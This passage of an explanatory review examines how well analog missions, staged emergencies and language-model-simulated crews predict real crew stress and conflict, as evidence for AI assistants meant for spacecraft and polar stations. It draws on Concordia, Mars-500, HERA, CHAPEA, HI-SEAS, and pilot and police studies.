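# Validity of Simulated Stress and Conflict Scenarios for AI Systems in Isolated, Confined and Extreme Environments

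## What are these environments, and why is AI for them built on simulations?

An isolated, confined and extreme (ICE) environment is a place where people live and work in close quarters, cut off from outside help, in surroundings they could not survive without equipment. Examples include Antarctic stations in winter, spacecraft and undersea habitats. Space agencies and technology companies are developing artificial intelligence (AI) assistants for crews in these places. Because there are few such crews and they rarely face real crises, developers rely heavily on simulations to train and test the assistants. In these simulations, volunteers live in mock spacecraft, people act out emergencies, or computer programs play the part of the crew. An assistant that performs well in a simulated crisis may not perform well in a real one. Most of the concepts for assessing this come from psychology and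 research on training simulators.

These environments differ a good deal. *Expedition Cognition* (Mogilever, Zuccarelli and colleagues, 2018), a review of caves as stand-ins for spaceflight, reports that the French-Italian Antarctic base Concordia houses about 15 people, while crews in NASA's undersea programme stay for two weeks at most. The environments share stresses that include danger, bad sleep, little privacy and slow rescue. Mogilever and colleagues argue that researchers should compare how people experience such environments, and that a place can stand in well for a spacecraft without looking like one.

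A controlled habitat is a building in which researchers reproduce isolation and confinement, set the conditions, and can end the mission when they need to. NASA calls such settings isolated, confined and controlled (ICC). *Increasing fidelity in lunar and martian analogs for behavioral health and performance research* (Rahill, Mulavara and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. HERA, the Human Exploration Research Analog at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, holds four volunteers in 148.6 cubic metres for about 45 days. The NEK facility in Moscow holds six, and one crew spent 520 days there on a simulated flight to Mars. Researchers in a controlled habitat can fix the food, temperature and hours of sleep, then repeat the mission with a new crew. At a polar station, by contrast, the residents have their own work to do and research comes second. But HERA volunteers know that they are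 still in Houston and that help is nearby if someone falls ill.

### What the AI is meant to do

Distance from Earth is one reason to put AI on a spacecraft. A radio message between Earth and Mars can take about 20 minutes each way, so a crew that asks mission control about a failing pump could wait 40 minutes or more for an answer. Engineers designed the International Space Station (ISS) to be run from the ground, but a crew on a Mars ship would have to diagnose many faults alone. Rahill and colleagues expect onboard systems to provide some of the knowledge that ground teams provide now.

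Medicine raises the same difficulty. In January 2026 NASA brought four astronauts home from the ISS about a month early because one of them needed medical imaging that the station did not have (Dinner, 2026, *NASA reveals the astronaut who required 1st medical evacuation from the International Space Station*). The agency's chief medical officer said at the time that there was still an open question about the diagnosis (Kapoor, 2026, *Four astronauts exit ISS in first-ever medical evacuation*). A crew halfway to Mars could not come home in a week, so Google and NASA have built a prototype, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA), to help a crew diagnose and treat symptoms without a doctor on the line. *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025) describes early trials on a range of medical scenarios, scored with a framework that examiners use to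 assess medical students' clinical skills. Kelly, a Google vice president, calls the results promising but gives no figures.

Other proposals concern the crew's state of mind. *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space* (Sharp, Kelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a suggestion by the researchers Gushin and Ryumin for a voice assistant or social robot that would track mood from speech and facial expression, offer news and games, and practise active listening, a counselling technique of listening closely and reflecting back what a person says. Unlike family on Earth, it could reply at once. A natural extension would be help with disputes, since a system that can detect tension between two voices might also try to ease it.

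There is very little evidence for these emotional roles. Sharp and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2024 for studies of virtual reality or AI intended to improve mood in space and similar settings. Of 3,390 records, 19 studies qualified, all of which tested virtual reality rather than AI.

A language model has since reached the ISS for more routine work. During his flight, the cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov said that it logged radio sessions, drafted messages to Earth and wrote reports. Mail.ru's *ИИ впервые в космосе* ("AI in space for the first time") added that the developers had adapted it to loud noise, jargon and mixed Russian and English. But in Sputnik's *俄宇航员：国际空间站上的人工智能系统尚未真正成为乘组的助手* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency after he landed in July 2026, he said that the station's AI was still being tested and was not yet a real assistant to the crew. He also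 said that the developers would have to adapt it to the noise, the terminology and the mixture of languages.

### Why real data are scarce

A developer would ideally train an assistant on recordings of many real crews in many real crises, but few such crews exist. Even a full year at HERA, with four missions of four people, yields only 16 participants. Polar stations have more residents, but Rahill and colleagues point out that researchers often cannot assign people who winter there to controlled conditions and that the teams are often much larger than a spacecraft crew.

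Crises are rarer still. The January 2026 return was the first medical evacuation in the station's 25 years of operation, according to Smithsonian magazine's *NASA to Bring ISS Crew Home Early*. Lesser emergencies and ordinary quarrels are surely more common, but a developer could wait generations for a hundred examples of any serious event.

When a crisis does occur, most of the details stay private. NASA at first withheld the name of the sick astronaut. Mike Fincke chose to identify himself in late February, but the nature of his illness remained undisclosed. Crew members who fall out with each other have at least as much reason to keep the recordings private, since their next assignment may depend on how colleagues and managers see them.

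Researchers cannot ethically make up for the shortage by creating the dangerous situations in which a crew would most need good advice. They may not cut a crew's water to a dangerous level to study how conflict develops, or start a fire on an orbiting station to record heart rates.

### Three kinds of simulation

Developers fill the gap with three kinds of simulation, and each can serve either to train an AI or to test it.

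An analog mission is a period in which people live on Earth under conditions chosen to resemble a space mission, often in a controlled habitat and sometimes in a cave or at a polar station. These missions are useful for training AI mainly because they produce recordings. Rahill and colleagues cite work that used analog crews' recorded conversations as an unobtrusive measure of workload, among other things, and a developer could train a stress monitor on similar recordings matched with the crew's own ratings. Developers can also use the missions to test a finished tool among people who have other work to do. *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk* (Le, 2026) reports that NASA connected a handheld ultrasound device to the CMO-DA and demonstrated real-time diagnosis with it during a simulated space mission. This is stronger evidence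 about whether the equipment works together than about how a frightened crew would use it.

A staged scenario is an invented emergency or dispute involving real people, who may or may not know it is invented. It lasts minutes or hours, while an analog mission lasts days or months, and researchers can stage a scenario during a mission. In several of the studies that Sharp and colleagues reviewed, volunteers had to find and put out a fire aboard a virtual ISS. In one, 62 people went through low-, medium- and high-stress versions, and their reported stress differed clearly between the three. Developers could train a stress detector on heart-rate recordings from such trials, labelled with the severity of the fire. To test an assistant, a developer can ask two volunteers to act out an argument in front of it while observers rate what it does.

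The third kind needs no human participants. A simulated user is a language model that plays the person talking to the assistant, and a simulated crew is a set of software agents, run by language models or fixed rules, that play a whole team. The developer describes a character ("a flight engineer, five months in, sleeping badly, convinced that the commander ignores her"), and the model writes that character's side of the conversation. Repeating this with thousands of characters produces dialogues for training the assistant. To test the assistant, the developer keeps it fixed, varies the characters, and counts how often a conversation ends badly. One night of computing can produce more quarrels than the records of polar exploration contain, but their realism is limited by the model that wrote them.

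### Fidelity and validity: a quarrel over water

Suppose the water recycler at a remote base has broken and the crew is on rations. An engineer accuses the doctor of taking more than her share, and she says he is using the shortage to settle an old score. An AI assistant with a microphone and speaker in the galley has to calm them down, and its developer wants to know beforehand whether it can.

Physical fidelity is the degree to which a simulation reproduces the look, sound and workings of the real place. A physically faithful simulation of this quarrel would have the cramped galley, the hum of the fans and a meter on the tap. Psychological fidelity is the degree to which a simulation produces the same mental states and social processes. Here those include thirst or the fear of it, months of accumulated irritation, and the knowledge that neither person can leave. *A Framework for the Testing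 and Validation of Simulated Environments*, a 2020 review of virtual reality in training, uses "psychological fidelity" only for the demands on perception and thought, and treats emotional response as a separate kind of fidelity. The broader sense is more useful here because a quarrel involves both.

The same building can provide one kind of fidelity without the other. Rahill and colleagues report, from preliminary data, that participants' ratings of stress and workload resembled those of ISS crews in only one of four HERA campaigns. In that campaign, researchers limited participants to five hours in bed on five nights a week.

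Validity concerns the conclusions that a test supports. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures what it is said to measure. If the developer scores the assistant on how courteous its sentences are, the test measures courtesy, and the engineer may still find the assistant infuriating. The same review recommends checking whether a training simulator separates experts from novices. Applied here, if the score measures what it is said to measure, experienced station leaders who take the assistant's place in the simulated quarrel should score higher than people who have never led anyone.

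*QEPro*, a paper on an emotional-intelligence test for French managers, defines ecological validity roughly as the degree to which test performance correlates with behaviour across a variety of real settings. The assistant might calm the quarrel in a quiet laboratory but fail to calm it at three in the morning, with four bystanders taking sides. Predictive validity is the degree to which test results forecast particular results in the field. If version A of the assistant settles more simulated quarrels than version B, the test has predictive validity if crews who winter with A also settle more of their real quarrels than crews who winter with B. Predictive validity matters most for a safety claim, but it is the hardest to establish because it requires observing crews through real winters.

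How realistic a simulation looks is a poor guide to its validity. Suppose researchers rebuild the galley down to the scratches on the table, and two volunteers who have had a large lunch and will go home at five stage a convincing shouting match there. When the assistant suggests that they take turns to speak, they agree, because they have no reason not to. The scene would persuade most visitors, but observers would learn almost nothing from it about two people who have been thirsty for a week. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* states that a simulation can feel realistic to its users and still be useless, while one that feels quite unrealistic can be an excellent training tool.

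A study of emergency doctors shows how this can happen even with a carefully made test. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an online emergency department where vital signs changed every ten seconds and untreated patients could die. The doctors who used it judged its content true to their work. For the 38 whose hospital records were available, the study compared two qualities in the simulation and in practice: how well a doctor told severe injuries from minor ones, and how readily the doctor transferred patients to a specialist centre. Skill at telling injuries apart correlated moderately (0.46) among doctors who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, but not among the rest. Readiness to transfer showed no reliable correlation (0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.12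 to 0.51), though the sample was small and the interval leaves room for a moderate link. Almost all the records predated the simulation, so the study did not test whether the simulation could predict later practice. The result still bears on the water quarrel, where an assistant has to recognise a serious dispute and be neither too quick nor too slow to step in. A simulation might measure how well the assistant recognises disputes but be a poor measure of when it steps in.

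Plain tests can predict well. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety in healthcare* gives the example of chicken breast, which teachers use to let students practise guiding a needle into a blood vessel by ultrasound. It looks nothing like a human body, but it has the physical properties that the task depends on. The equivalent for social skill is the situational judgement test, which describes a problem at work in writing and offers several possible responses to evaluate. Such a test could present the water quarrel in four lines of text. Scores on these tests generally predict the interpersonal side of real job performance, according to the meta-analyses cited in *Assessing professionalism in mental health clinicians*. *The validity and incremental validity of knowledge tests, low-fidelity simulations, and high-fidelity simulations* (Lievens and Patterson, 2011)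 found the same link to job performance in 196 applicants for advanced posts. In that study, adding the more realistic exercises of an assessment centre improved the prediction beyond what the written test achieved.

All of this evidence comes from human candidates in ordinary workplaces, and it may not carry over to AI. A person's written answers partly reflect habits they will bring to the job. A language model may pick the textbook answer to a written question about a quarrel and then handle a shouting match badly.

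Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in operation. It occurs, for example, when an assistant trained on quarrels between rested volunteers speaking clear English in a quiet room is used to analyze a quarrel between two exhausted people switching between Russian and English over the noise of the fans.

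## Do crews in simulated missions behave like crews in real isolation?

An assistant meant to notice rising tension in a crew needs examples of it, and many would come from volunteers in controlled habitats. These volunteers behave in some ways like crews in real isolation. In both settings, people have felt lonelier or less supported over the months, and some crews have split into smaller groups. But researchers recorded increasing conflict during an Antarctic winter and did not see the same increase in a 520-day simulated flight to Mars. They cannot say how much of that difference comes from real danger, because the two crews also differed in size, training and the questions they answered.

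### A winter at Concordia

In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) followed 12 members of one crew for ten months at Concordia, a research station on the East Antarctic plateau. All were French or Italian except the European Space Agency's doctor. Concordia is 3,200 metres above sea level and 560 kilometres from the nearest other station, and nobody can reach it from mid-February to mid-November.

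The crew wore small radio sensors on their chests during the day for two weeks in each of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, then answered questionnaires about that period. A pair of sensors registered a contact when the wearers faced each other within about 1.5 metres. Sensors on the walls of shared rooms recorded where people met.

Loneliness and conflict rose over the winter, while cohesion (the sense of being a united team) fell. Crew members also rated their own work lower. On a scale from 1 to 5, conflict rose by an estimated 0.35 points per time step (95% interval 0.19 to 0.53) and cohesion fell by 0.42 (0.27 to 0.59).

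The evidence on suspicion is weaker. The questionnaire measured two kinds, the belief that others are watching or gossiping about you and the belief that they mean you harm. On a scale from 16 to 80, the average score for the first kind rose from 18.5 in month 3 to 22.4 in month 6, during the polar night. Both averages are near the bottom of the scale. One person scored above 40 on both kinds, which counts as severe, but the rise remained when the researchers left that person out. A test across all four rounds showed no significant change, and the researchers chose to compare months 3 and 6 after looking at a graph of the scores. The p-value they report for that comparison, 0.03, matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.06. However, a model that used every available answer did show an upward trend in both kinds of suspicion.

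In rounds when people had more contact than was usual for them, they tended to report more conflict and suspicion and less cohesion. Cantisani and colleagues suggest that close confinement, rather than isolation alone, may produce the strain. Their sensor data cannot confirm or rule this out because they do not distinguish arguments from friendly conversation. Unhappy people may also seek out more company, or work schedules may bring certain people together. The researchers report in their results that daily contact fell between the first round and the last, but in their discussion they describe it as tending to increase. If contact fell, its link with conflict is harder to explain, because conflict was rising at the time.

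The contact records have large gaps. Worn sensors registered no contact on about 40% of person-days, compared with about 10% for the sensors on the walls, so faulty equipment probably doesn't explain all of the gaps. The study allowed people to take their sensors off, and the doctor noticed that some did so on purpose, occasionally when they were withdrawing from the others. A day with no recorded contact could therefore mean that someone was alone or that they weren't wearing the sensor. An AI monitor that relied on such sensors might lose its data just when a crew member was withdrawing.

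Two crew members left for medical reasons after the first round, and two others replaced them, presumably before winter closed the station. The crew that reported more conflict in month 9 therefore differed slightly from the original one, and the change itself may have unsettled the group. French and Italian members also spent a growing share of their contact time with people of their own nationality, and this share was highest in month 9.

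Cantisani and colleagues acknowledge that this is a sample of one for any claim about how crews behave. They cite research on three winter crews at the South Pole whose social networks and states of mind developed quite differently from year to year.

### Conflict in controlled habitats

Mars-500, a 520-day simulated flight, lasted longer than the Concordia winter. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) studied its crew of three Russian men, two western European men and one Chinese man. They lived in 550 cubic metres in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. The men completed every weekly questionnaire, which asked about their mood and whether they had been in conflict with a crewmate or with mission control.

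Over the whole mission, the Moscow crew reported 8 conflicts with one another and 41 with mission control. Conflicts with mission control peaked around the simulated landing on Mars, with 23 before it and 12 after. Nobody left early, and Basner and colleagues found no sign of a serious unresolved conflict. This looks very different from Concordia, where friction within the crew grew, but the comparison is rough because the Concordia crew rated how much conflict there was, while the Moscow crew reported only whether any had occurred. A quarrel that grew steadily worse would therefore have looked the same in Moscow's reports every week.

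The averages also don't show that two men had a hard time. Together they reported 85% of the conflicts. One had symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, mostly below the threshold for mild depression, and the other developed lasting insomnia. Two of their crewmates showed no disturbance. Most of these differences appeared early and persisted, so Basner and colleagues suggested that a much shorter confinement might reveal who is vulnerable.

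Serious conflict can occur in a controlled habitat. In SFINCSS-99, an earlier simulation at the same institute, one participant left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. Basner and colleagues note that the three groups in SFINCSS-99 had not known each other or trained together beforehand, whereas the Mars-500 crew had trained as a team. Preparation may therefore explain some of the calm in Mars-500.

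Larger samples come from HERA and from SIRIUS, a series of international missions in the Moscow facility. Bell, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*, combined data from 64 people, 52 in 45-day HERA missions and 12 in two SIRIUS missions that lasted 120 and 240 days. Every 10 to 20 days, participants rated how supported they felt on a scale from 6 to 42. In most missions, they gave separate ratings for crewmates, family and friends, the organisation running the mission, and the public.

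Support from all four sources declined, and support from the public declined most steeply. Overall support fell slowly, by about 0.02 points a day, or less than one point over a HERA mission and about 4.5 points over 240 days. Crewmates received the highest average rating, and their support was related to how stressed people felt in the evening, while overall support was not. In the 120-day mission, support from crewmates rose as support from family fell, as if people were turning to each other. This pattern was less clear in the 240-day crew.

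None of this measures conflict directly, but the falling support is consistent with the growing loneliness at Concordia. There is also a parallel between Concordia's national groups and the 240-day SIRIUS crew. According to a study that Rahill and colleagues summarise, the SIRIUS crew stayed fragmented and had fewer workable relationships than teams living normally, although it kept up more motivating ones.

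Very short missions can give the opposite impression. Shved, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of isolation, crowding, and different psychological countermeasures on crew behavior*, put four men and two women into a 50-cubic-metre chamber for 14 days, with so few berths that two of them slept on mattresses in the aisle. Anxiety was highest before the mission and on its first day, and the crew became more cohesive, apart from one member who grew distant from the rest. The researchers had expected tension to build. A crew that grows closer in its first two weeks may well become divided in its sixth month, which a 14-day mission cannot record.

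Some missions combine features of both settings. *Team Effectiveness and Person-Environment Adaptation in an Analog Lunar Habitat* (Kjærgaard, Leon and Chterev, 2022) describes two Danish architects who spent 60 days in a mock lunar habitat on the coast of Greenland. They were alone at the site and had no daylight for much of the time, but they had two backup huts and daily contact with mission control. In week 4 they had a major disagreement, and both men's moods worsened. Both came to rate their teamwork as less effective, though one rated how well they understood their roles higher after the mission than before it. Both also reported feeling close throughout. Because the study had only two participants, who had known each other for years and differed sharply in personality, it cannot show whether the remoteness made any difference.

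### What the CHAPEA crew said

The most recent long simulation, part of NASA's Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA), ended on 31 October 2026. In CHAPEA, four volunteers live for 378 days in a 158-square-metre mock Mars base in Houston. Messages took up to 22 minutes each way. Co-investigator Suzanne Bell explained in Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026) that the second crew had no contact with the outside world for two weeks, to imitate a period when the Sun blocks radio signals.

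The crew of NASA's second CHAPEA mission sounded cheerful when they came out. In NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, the medical officer, Ellen Ellis, says that "most days, I don't feel isolated" and credits her three teammates. The flight engineer, James Spicer, told the others that they had made the year a joy. Ellis's remarks at the ceremony were sharper. She called the crew "analog astronauts living in captivity of our own free will", according to Interaksyon's *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026).

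These public statements, some made in front of family and NASA managers, do not establish how the crew got on, since a crew that had quarrelled all year might have said much the same. When the four came out, they still had two weeks of evaluations and interviews to complete, which NASA's researchers planned to use in interpreting the data. Ellis's remark fits what Bell and colleagues found about the importance of crewmates, but it is one person's recollection.

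### Why a simulated crew might behave differently

The most obvious difference is that help can reach a simulated crew and volunteers can leave. The Mars-500 crew, for example, were free to withdraw at any time. This freedom could affect a quarrel even if nobody leaves, because a person who stays by choice may find a difficult colleague easier to bear. *Human social isolation and stress* (Tonon, de Abreu et al., 2024) records whether participants in 28 studies of isolation could end it early. Submariners and most Antarctic winter crews could not, while volunteers in ordinary laboratory experiments generally could. For the five simulated space missions in the review, it found no report of whether participants could leave. That is a serious omission if freedom to leave is one of the main differences between simulated and real isolation.

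Volunteers in a habitat also know when they will get out. Tonon and colleagues found that stress tends to be higher when people are isolated for longer, and when they expect to be. But knowing the end date probably explains little of the difference between Moscow and Concordia, since people at Concordia also know roughly when the first aircraft will come. It would matter more in a comparison with the crew of a damaged spacecraft who did not know when they could return.

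Duration is a stronger candidate. Suspicion at Concordia rose between months 3 and 6. If a similar change occurs in habitats, HERA missions are too short to show it, because they end after six and a half weeks. Mars-500 and CHAPEA are long enough, but they have had only three crews between them.

Selection has a less predictable effect. HERA takes people who resemble astronauts in age, education and psychological resilience. According to ABC News' *NASA's Mars simulator crew emerged after 378 days*, CHAPEA volunteers must be healthy non-smokers aged 30 to 55 with a master's degree in science or engineering and relevant experience, or a background as a pilot or in the military. People like this may quarrel less than the average resident of a remote base. But spacecraft crews are also strictly selected, so habitat volunteers may resemble them more closely in this respect than many polar workers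 do. Rahill and colleagues point out that crews at McMurdo, the large American station, no longer undergo psychological screening. Conflict still rose in the Concordia crew, which had been screened.

Ethics rules also limit how hard researchers can make life in a habitat. At HERA, they restricted sleep in one campaign and reduced privacy in the toilet and sleeping areas in another. Rahill and colleagues cite work showing that crew members' reactions slowed over the sleep-restricted missions. But HERA crews don't have to worry that a colleague's carelessness with a valve will kill them. Basner and colleagues list the threat to life among the stresses that Mars-500 could not reproduce.

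### Crews may not report their conflicts

Most of what researchers know about conflict comes from asking people about it. Before Mars-500 began, each man completed a questionnaire designed to measure his tendency to present himself favorably. On a scale from 0 to 100, the man who later reported depressive symptoms scored 25, and his crewmates scored between 56 and 81. Basner and colleagues warn that the crewmates may have had similar troubles and not reported them.

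Other data from the mission support this suspicion. Three of the men never ticked any item on the depression questionnaire in 74 weeks, although its items included tiredness and changes in sleep. Yet wrist monitors showed that one of them had started sleeping in two blocks and another was living on a 25-hour day. The third gave himself some of the highest tiredness ratings in the crew on a different form. The men may not have regarded these things as symptoms, but an AI trained only on the depression questionnaire would have learned that all three were well.

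The flattery score does not reliably identify who was holding back. The man with insomnia scored 81, as high as anyone, but reported a third of all the conflicts.

The 14-day chamber study also produced conflicting results. The questionnaires showed no growing tension, but software that analysed faces in the crew's daily video reports detected more anger and sadness over time in four of the six members. Such software is a rough guide to what people feel, so this does not prove that they were hiding anything, but the conflict is a reason for developers to collect more than one kind of measurement.

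People at real stations also have reasons not to report conflict, and the Concordia results also rest on questionnaires. Under-reporting could therefore hide conflict in both settings, and nobody has measured where it hides more. Unlike real crews, though, volunteers in a simulation may stay silent because they want to keep the simulation going.

### An accident at HI-SEAS

That motive affected how the sixth HI-SEAS crew handled a medical emergency in February 2018. HI-SEAS was a series of simulated Mars missions in a dome on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, run by the University of Hawaii with NASA funding. The Atlantic's *When a Mars Simulation Goes Wrong* (2018) reconstructs the end of the sixth mission, largely from interviews.

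Four people had moved into the dome for an eight-month mission. On the fourth day, the power failed after cloudy weather had drained the batteries. While the crew were switching to a generator, one of them got an electric shock, probably from exposed wiring in a circuit breaker, according to crew member Lisa Stojanovski. The mission's doctor did not answer the phone. The commander, Sukjin Han, called the emergency services, but only to ask for advice, because bringing an ambulance crew into the dome would break the simulation. Stojanovski thought they needed an ambulance at once. When the injured person got worse, she rang the principal investigator, who told the crew to call the emergency services again. This time they asked for an ambulance.

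The ambulance took 43 minutes to arrive. As it pulled up, Han stopped Stojanovski from going outside, and she lost her temper. He told The Atlantic that he was partly trying to calm her and that he had never put the simulation above anyone's safety. The hospital released the injured person after a few hours. Stojanovski then withdrew over what she saw as a poor attitude to safety, and the mission ended because the rules required at least four people.

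The crew's behaviour that morning is a poor model for a crew on Mars. They argued about whether to call for help, but no ambulance could reach a crew on Mars. They hesitated partly because they did not want to ruin an experiment, which would not worry a Mars crew. The mission then ended because of the danger, so researchers learned nothing about how the four would have lived together for the next eight months, after a frightening accident and a bitter disagreement about it. In a real winter the crew would have had to stay, and those months might have been the most useful for training an assistant to handle conflict.

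An earlier HI-SEAS crew shows how differently people can treat a pretended loss. When one member had to withdraw because of a chronic illness, the others decided that, within the simulation, he had died. He stood in the mock airlock for five minutes, then walked out to the staff waiting to drive him down the mountain.

### Control and realism

Researchers who favour controlled habitats argue that Antarctic stations make it hard to identify causes. Shved and colleagues point out that winter crews endure extreme cold and thin air along with isolation, so a change in mood could come from any of the three. The chronic lack of oxygen at Concordia might affect sleep and temper even in a crew that was not isolated. In a habitat the air is normal, and researchers can change one condition while holding the rest constant.

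Researchers can also repeat a simulated mission. NASA planned three nearly identical CHAPEA missions so that researchers could combine the data. Bell told ABC News that this would help them rule out the "anomaly of a particular crew".

In practice the control is incomplete, because each HERA campaign took place in different years with different people. Bell and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference in support between the campaigns that restricted sleep, limited privacy or required crews to work more independently. Perhaps these hardships affect support to a similar degree. But each campaign had only 16 to 20 participants, in crews of four, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

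The case for natural settings is that people there face real consequences. Cantisani and colleagues argue that habitats lack the full psychological stress of a space mission because outsiders can still get in when something goes wrong. Crews in natural settings are also there for a different reason. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions* (Bell, Brown and Mitchell, 2019) defines natural settings as those where the team would exist without the research. A habitat crew's main job is to take part in a study, whereas Concordia station needs its electrician and plumber even if they stop speaking to each other.

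Even so, a winter station is an imperfect model of a spacecraft. Basner and colleagues object that winter crews have no space mission to carry out, may differ from astronaut crews in size and make-up, and rarely stay longer than a year.

HERA is the better place to test whether a voice monitor can detect lost sleep, because researchers there control how much the crew sleeps. A developer who wants to test whether a monitor can detect growing mistrust among people who cannot leave would need a winter station, and more than one winter, because the South Pole crews differed so much.

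### Few direct comparisons with spaceflight

Almost all the evidence so far compares one stand-in for spaceflight with another. Few studies compare answers to the same questions from crews in habitats and crews in orbit. In one such comparison, preliminary HERA ratings of stress and workload resembled those from the ISS in only one campaign.

*When people start getting real* describes a survey of living skills, meaning how well people live together. Astronauts on the ISS answered it about every 30 days, along with short versions of the cohesion and performance questions that researchers use in the HERA and SIRIUS simulations. These data are suited to a direct comparison between real and simulated missions. But on the living-skills survey the astronauts rated only the crew as a whole, not each crewmate, so their answers cannot show whether friction came from one difficult person or from a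 crew split into two groups.

Even if simulated crews behaved much like ISS crews, that would not show that they behave like a Mars crew. Bell and colleagues note that astronauts on the station can talk to their families in real time, which a crew near Mars could not do. The CHAPEA volunteers lived in Houston but waited up to 44 minutes for a reply, so in that respect their situation was closer to a Mars crew's than that of anyone who has lived on the station.

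## Do people in a staged emergency react as they do in a real one?

Staged emergencies, such as a mock fire or an acted quarrel, provoke stress, sometimes less than real ones and sometimes more. Military pilots had much lower heart rates in a simulator than on the same mission in the air, but surgical trainees had higher heart rates in a simulated exam than when they treated injured patients. Most studies that compare the same kind of professional in both situations have fewer than 30 participants. The studies come from hospitals, police forces and air forces, so their results may not carry over to isolated, confined and extreme environments.

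### How researchers build a staged scenario

Suppose a developer wants to know how a crew of four will deal with smoke in a mock spacecraft, and whether an AI assistant helps. The developer first chooses the real event to represent and the behaviour to observe, such as how quickly the crew finds the source of the smoke and whether they keep each other informed while they search.

Researchers then script the cues and their timing, so that every crew meets the same faults at the same moments. The script might call for a smell of smoke at the start, an alarm after two minutes and a failed fan after five. In the flight-simulator experiments described in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, researchers fixed the points where each failure began and ended, and prepared a more urgent and a less urgent version. In *Physiological Responses to Organizational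 Stressors Among Police Managers*, Di Nota, Scott and colleagues (2024) gave Finnish police officers a 22-minute computer exercise about a mass shooting. The video paused seven times, and each time the officers had 20 seconds to type a decision.

The developer then adds stressors. For the officers, these were the 20-second limit and the sirens in the video. In the mock spacecraft, the developer could delay mission control's replies by 20 minutes, or run the scenario after several short nights, as in the HERA campaign that restricted sleep. If all of these changed at once, nobody could tell which had upset the crew, so a careful design varies only one at a time.

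Some scenarios need actors. In one staged by Di Nota and colleagues, an officer had to tell a subordinate that they would not be promoted. The actor, the same instructor every time, took the news calmly at first, then stood up, slammed the table and shouted. In another, officers walked into a meeting where colleagues were already arguing. The actors were told to keep arguing for a while but to obey the officer in the end. That ending suits a training exercise, but an AI trained on recordings of the scenario could learn that firm instructions always end a quarrel.

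Researchers also need measurements from before the scenario, because a fast heartbeat is hard to interpret without a resting rate for comparison. Peek, Moore and Arnold (2023), in *Psychophysiological fidelity*, recorded hospital staff at rest, after an emergency call but before treatment, during treatment, and 20 minutes afterwards. A control scenario without the threat also helps. *Monitoring the impact of scenario based use of force simulations*, an evaluation of training in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, reports that officers' hearts sped up during verbal and physical contact, with the same pattern in the control scenario. A heart-rate alarm based only on the threatening scenarios might therefore detect conversation and movement rather than threat.

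The result can depend on which measure of stress is used. In *Cortisol and alpha-amylase as stress response indicators during pre-hospital emergency medicine training*, a study of 41 emergency doctors and paramedics, levels of the enzyme alpha-amylase in saliva rose in every simulated emergency, while levels of the stress hormone cortisol barely changed. Many other studies use heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which usually decreases under stress. But *Stress-Activity Mapping*, a study of police on duty, describes this measure as unreliable when people are moving and recommends average heart rate corrected for movement.

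Questionnaires can miss changes that heart measurements detect. *Stress level and heart rate variability in police post-occurrence of bank robbery* followed elite officers through a shift in which they answered a real robbery call. Their heart rate variability fell, but their reported stress did not change significantly. The researchers took the measurements at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., so a long day's work may explain some of the fall.

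Finally, the script needs a stopping rule. Ji, Langley and colleagues (2023), in *Heart rate responses in critical care trainees during airway intubation*, ended a simulated emergency one minute after the doctor had put a breathing tube into a mannequin's windpipe, or after 15 minutes if the doctor had not managed it. A crew scenario also needs a rule for stopping early if someone gets hurt or becomes badly distressed. The HI-SEAS crew hesitated over calling an ambulance, which is a good reason to have somebody outside the simulation decide when to stop early.

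### Pilots and police

In *Impact of Real and Simulated Flights on Psychophysiological Response of Military Pilots* (2021), Fuentes-García, Clemente-Suárez and colleagues had 12 experienced Spanish pilots fly the same 45-minute combat mission in an F-5 jet and in a simulator, on consecutive days and in random order. The pilots' heart rates averaged 94 beats a minute in the air and 71 in the simulator, almost the same as their resting rate of 70.

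Fear may not explain much of this difference. A jet vibrates, and its turns put the body under forces that the simulator cannot reproduce. The pilots' scores for anxious thoughts were almost the same before the real flight (6.9) and the simulated one (7.0). A longer questionnaire showed slightly more anxiety before the real flight (27.4 against 24.8 on a scale from 20 to 80), but both scores are low. The review *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* cites work that found no significant difference in cortisol between real and simulated combat missions. It still recommends simulators as a complement to real flight, not a replacement.

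Police scenarios can produce stress close to that of real calls, at least at its peak. *Highly realistic scenario based training simulates the psychophysiology of real world use of force encounters* (Andersen, Pitel and colleagues, 2016) studied 24 officers from two SWAT teams, which handle the most dangerous police operations. Their stress responses in highly realistic scenarios were correlated with those on active duty. Classroom scenarios produced very little stress, and responses to them were not significantly related to those on emergency calls.

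Di Nota and colleagues list heart rates from earlier research, including those of 24 tactical officers, 17 from Finland and 7 from Canada. Their heart rates peaked at an average of 149 beats a minute in realistic scenarios and 146 in field incidents. These averages are close, but peak heart rate also depends on how hard officers run and how much they carry.

The same list includes a comparison of 54 Dutch officers in a live scenario and one in virtual reality. Their average heart rates were almost equal (89 and 91 beats per minute), but the peak was 137 in the live scenario and 126 in the virtual one. A less physical simulation can therefore produce a weaker peak reaction even when the average is about the same.

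There is less evidence about mistakes. The researcher Judith Andersen told the police magazine Blue Line that officers made significantly fewer lethal-force errors in live scenarios than in video ones, and that their hearts reacted more strongly. She suggested that the officers were more engaged in the live ones. But the live and video scenarios differed in content, and neither involved a real incident, so the result is little help in estimating how often officers make mistakes on duty.

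### Hospital staff

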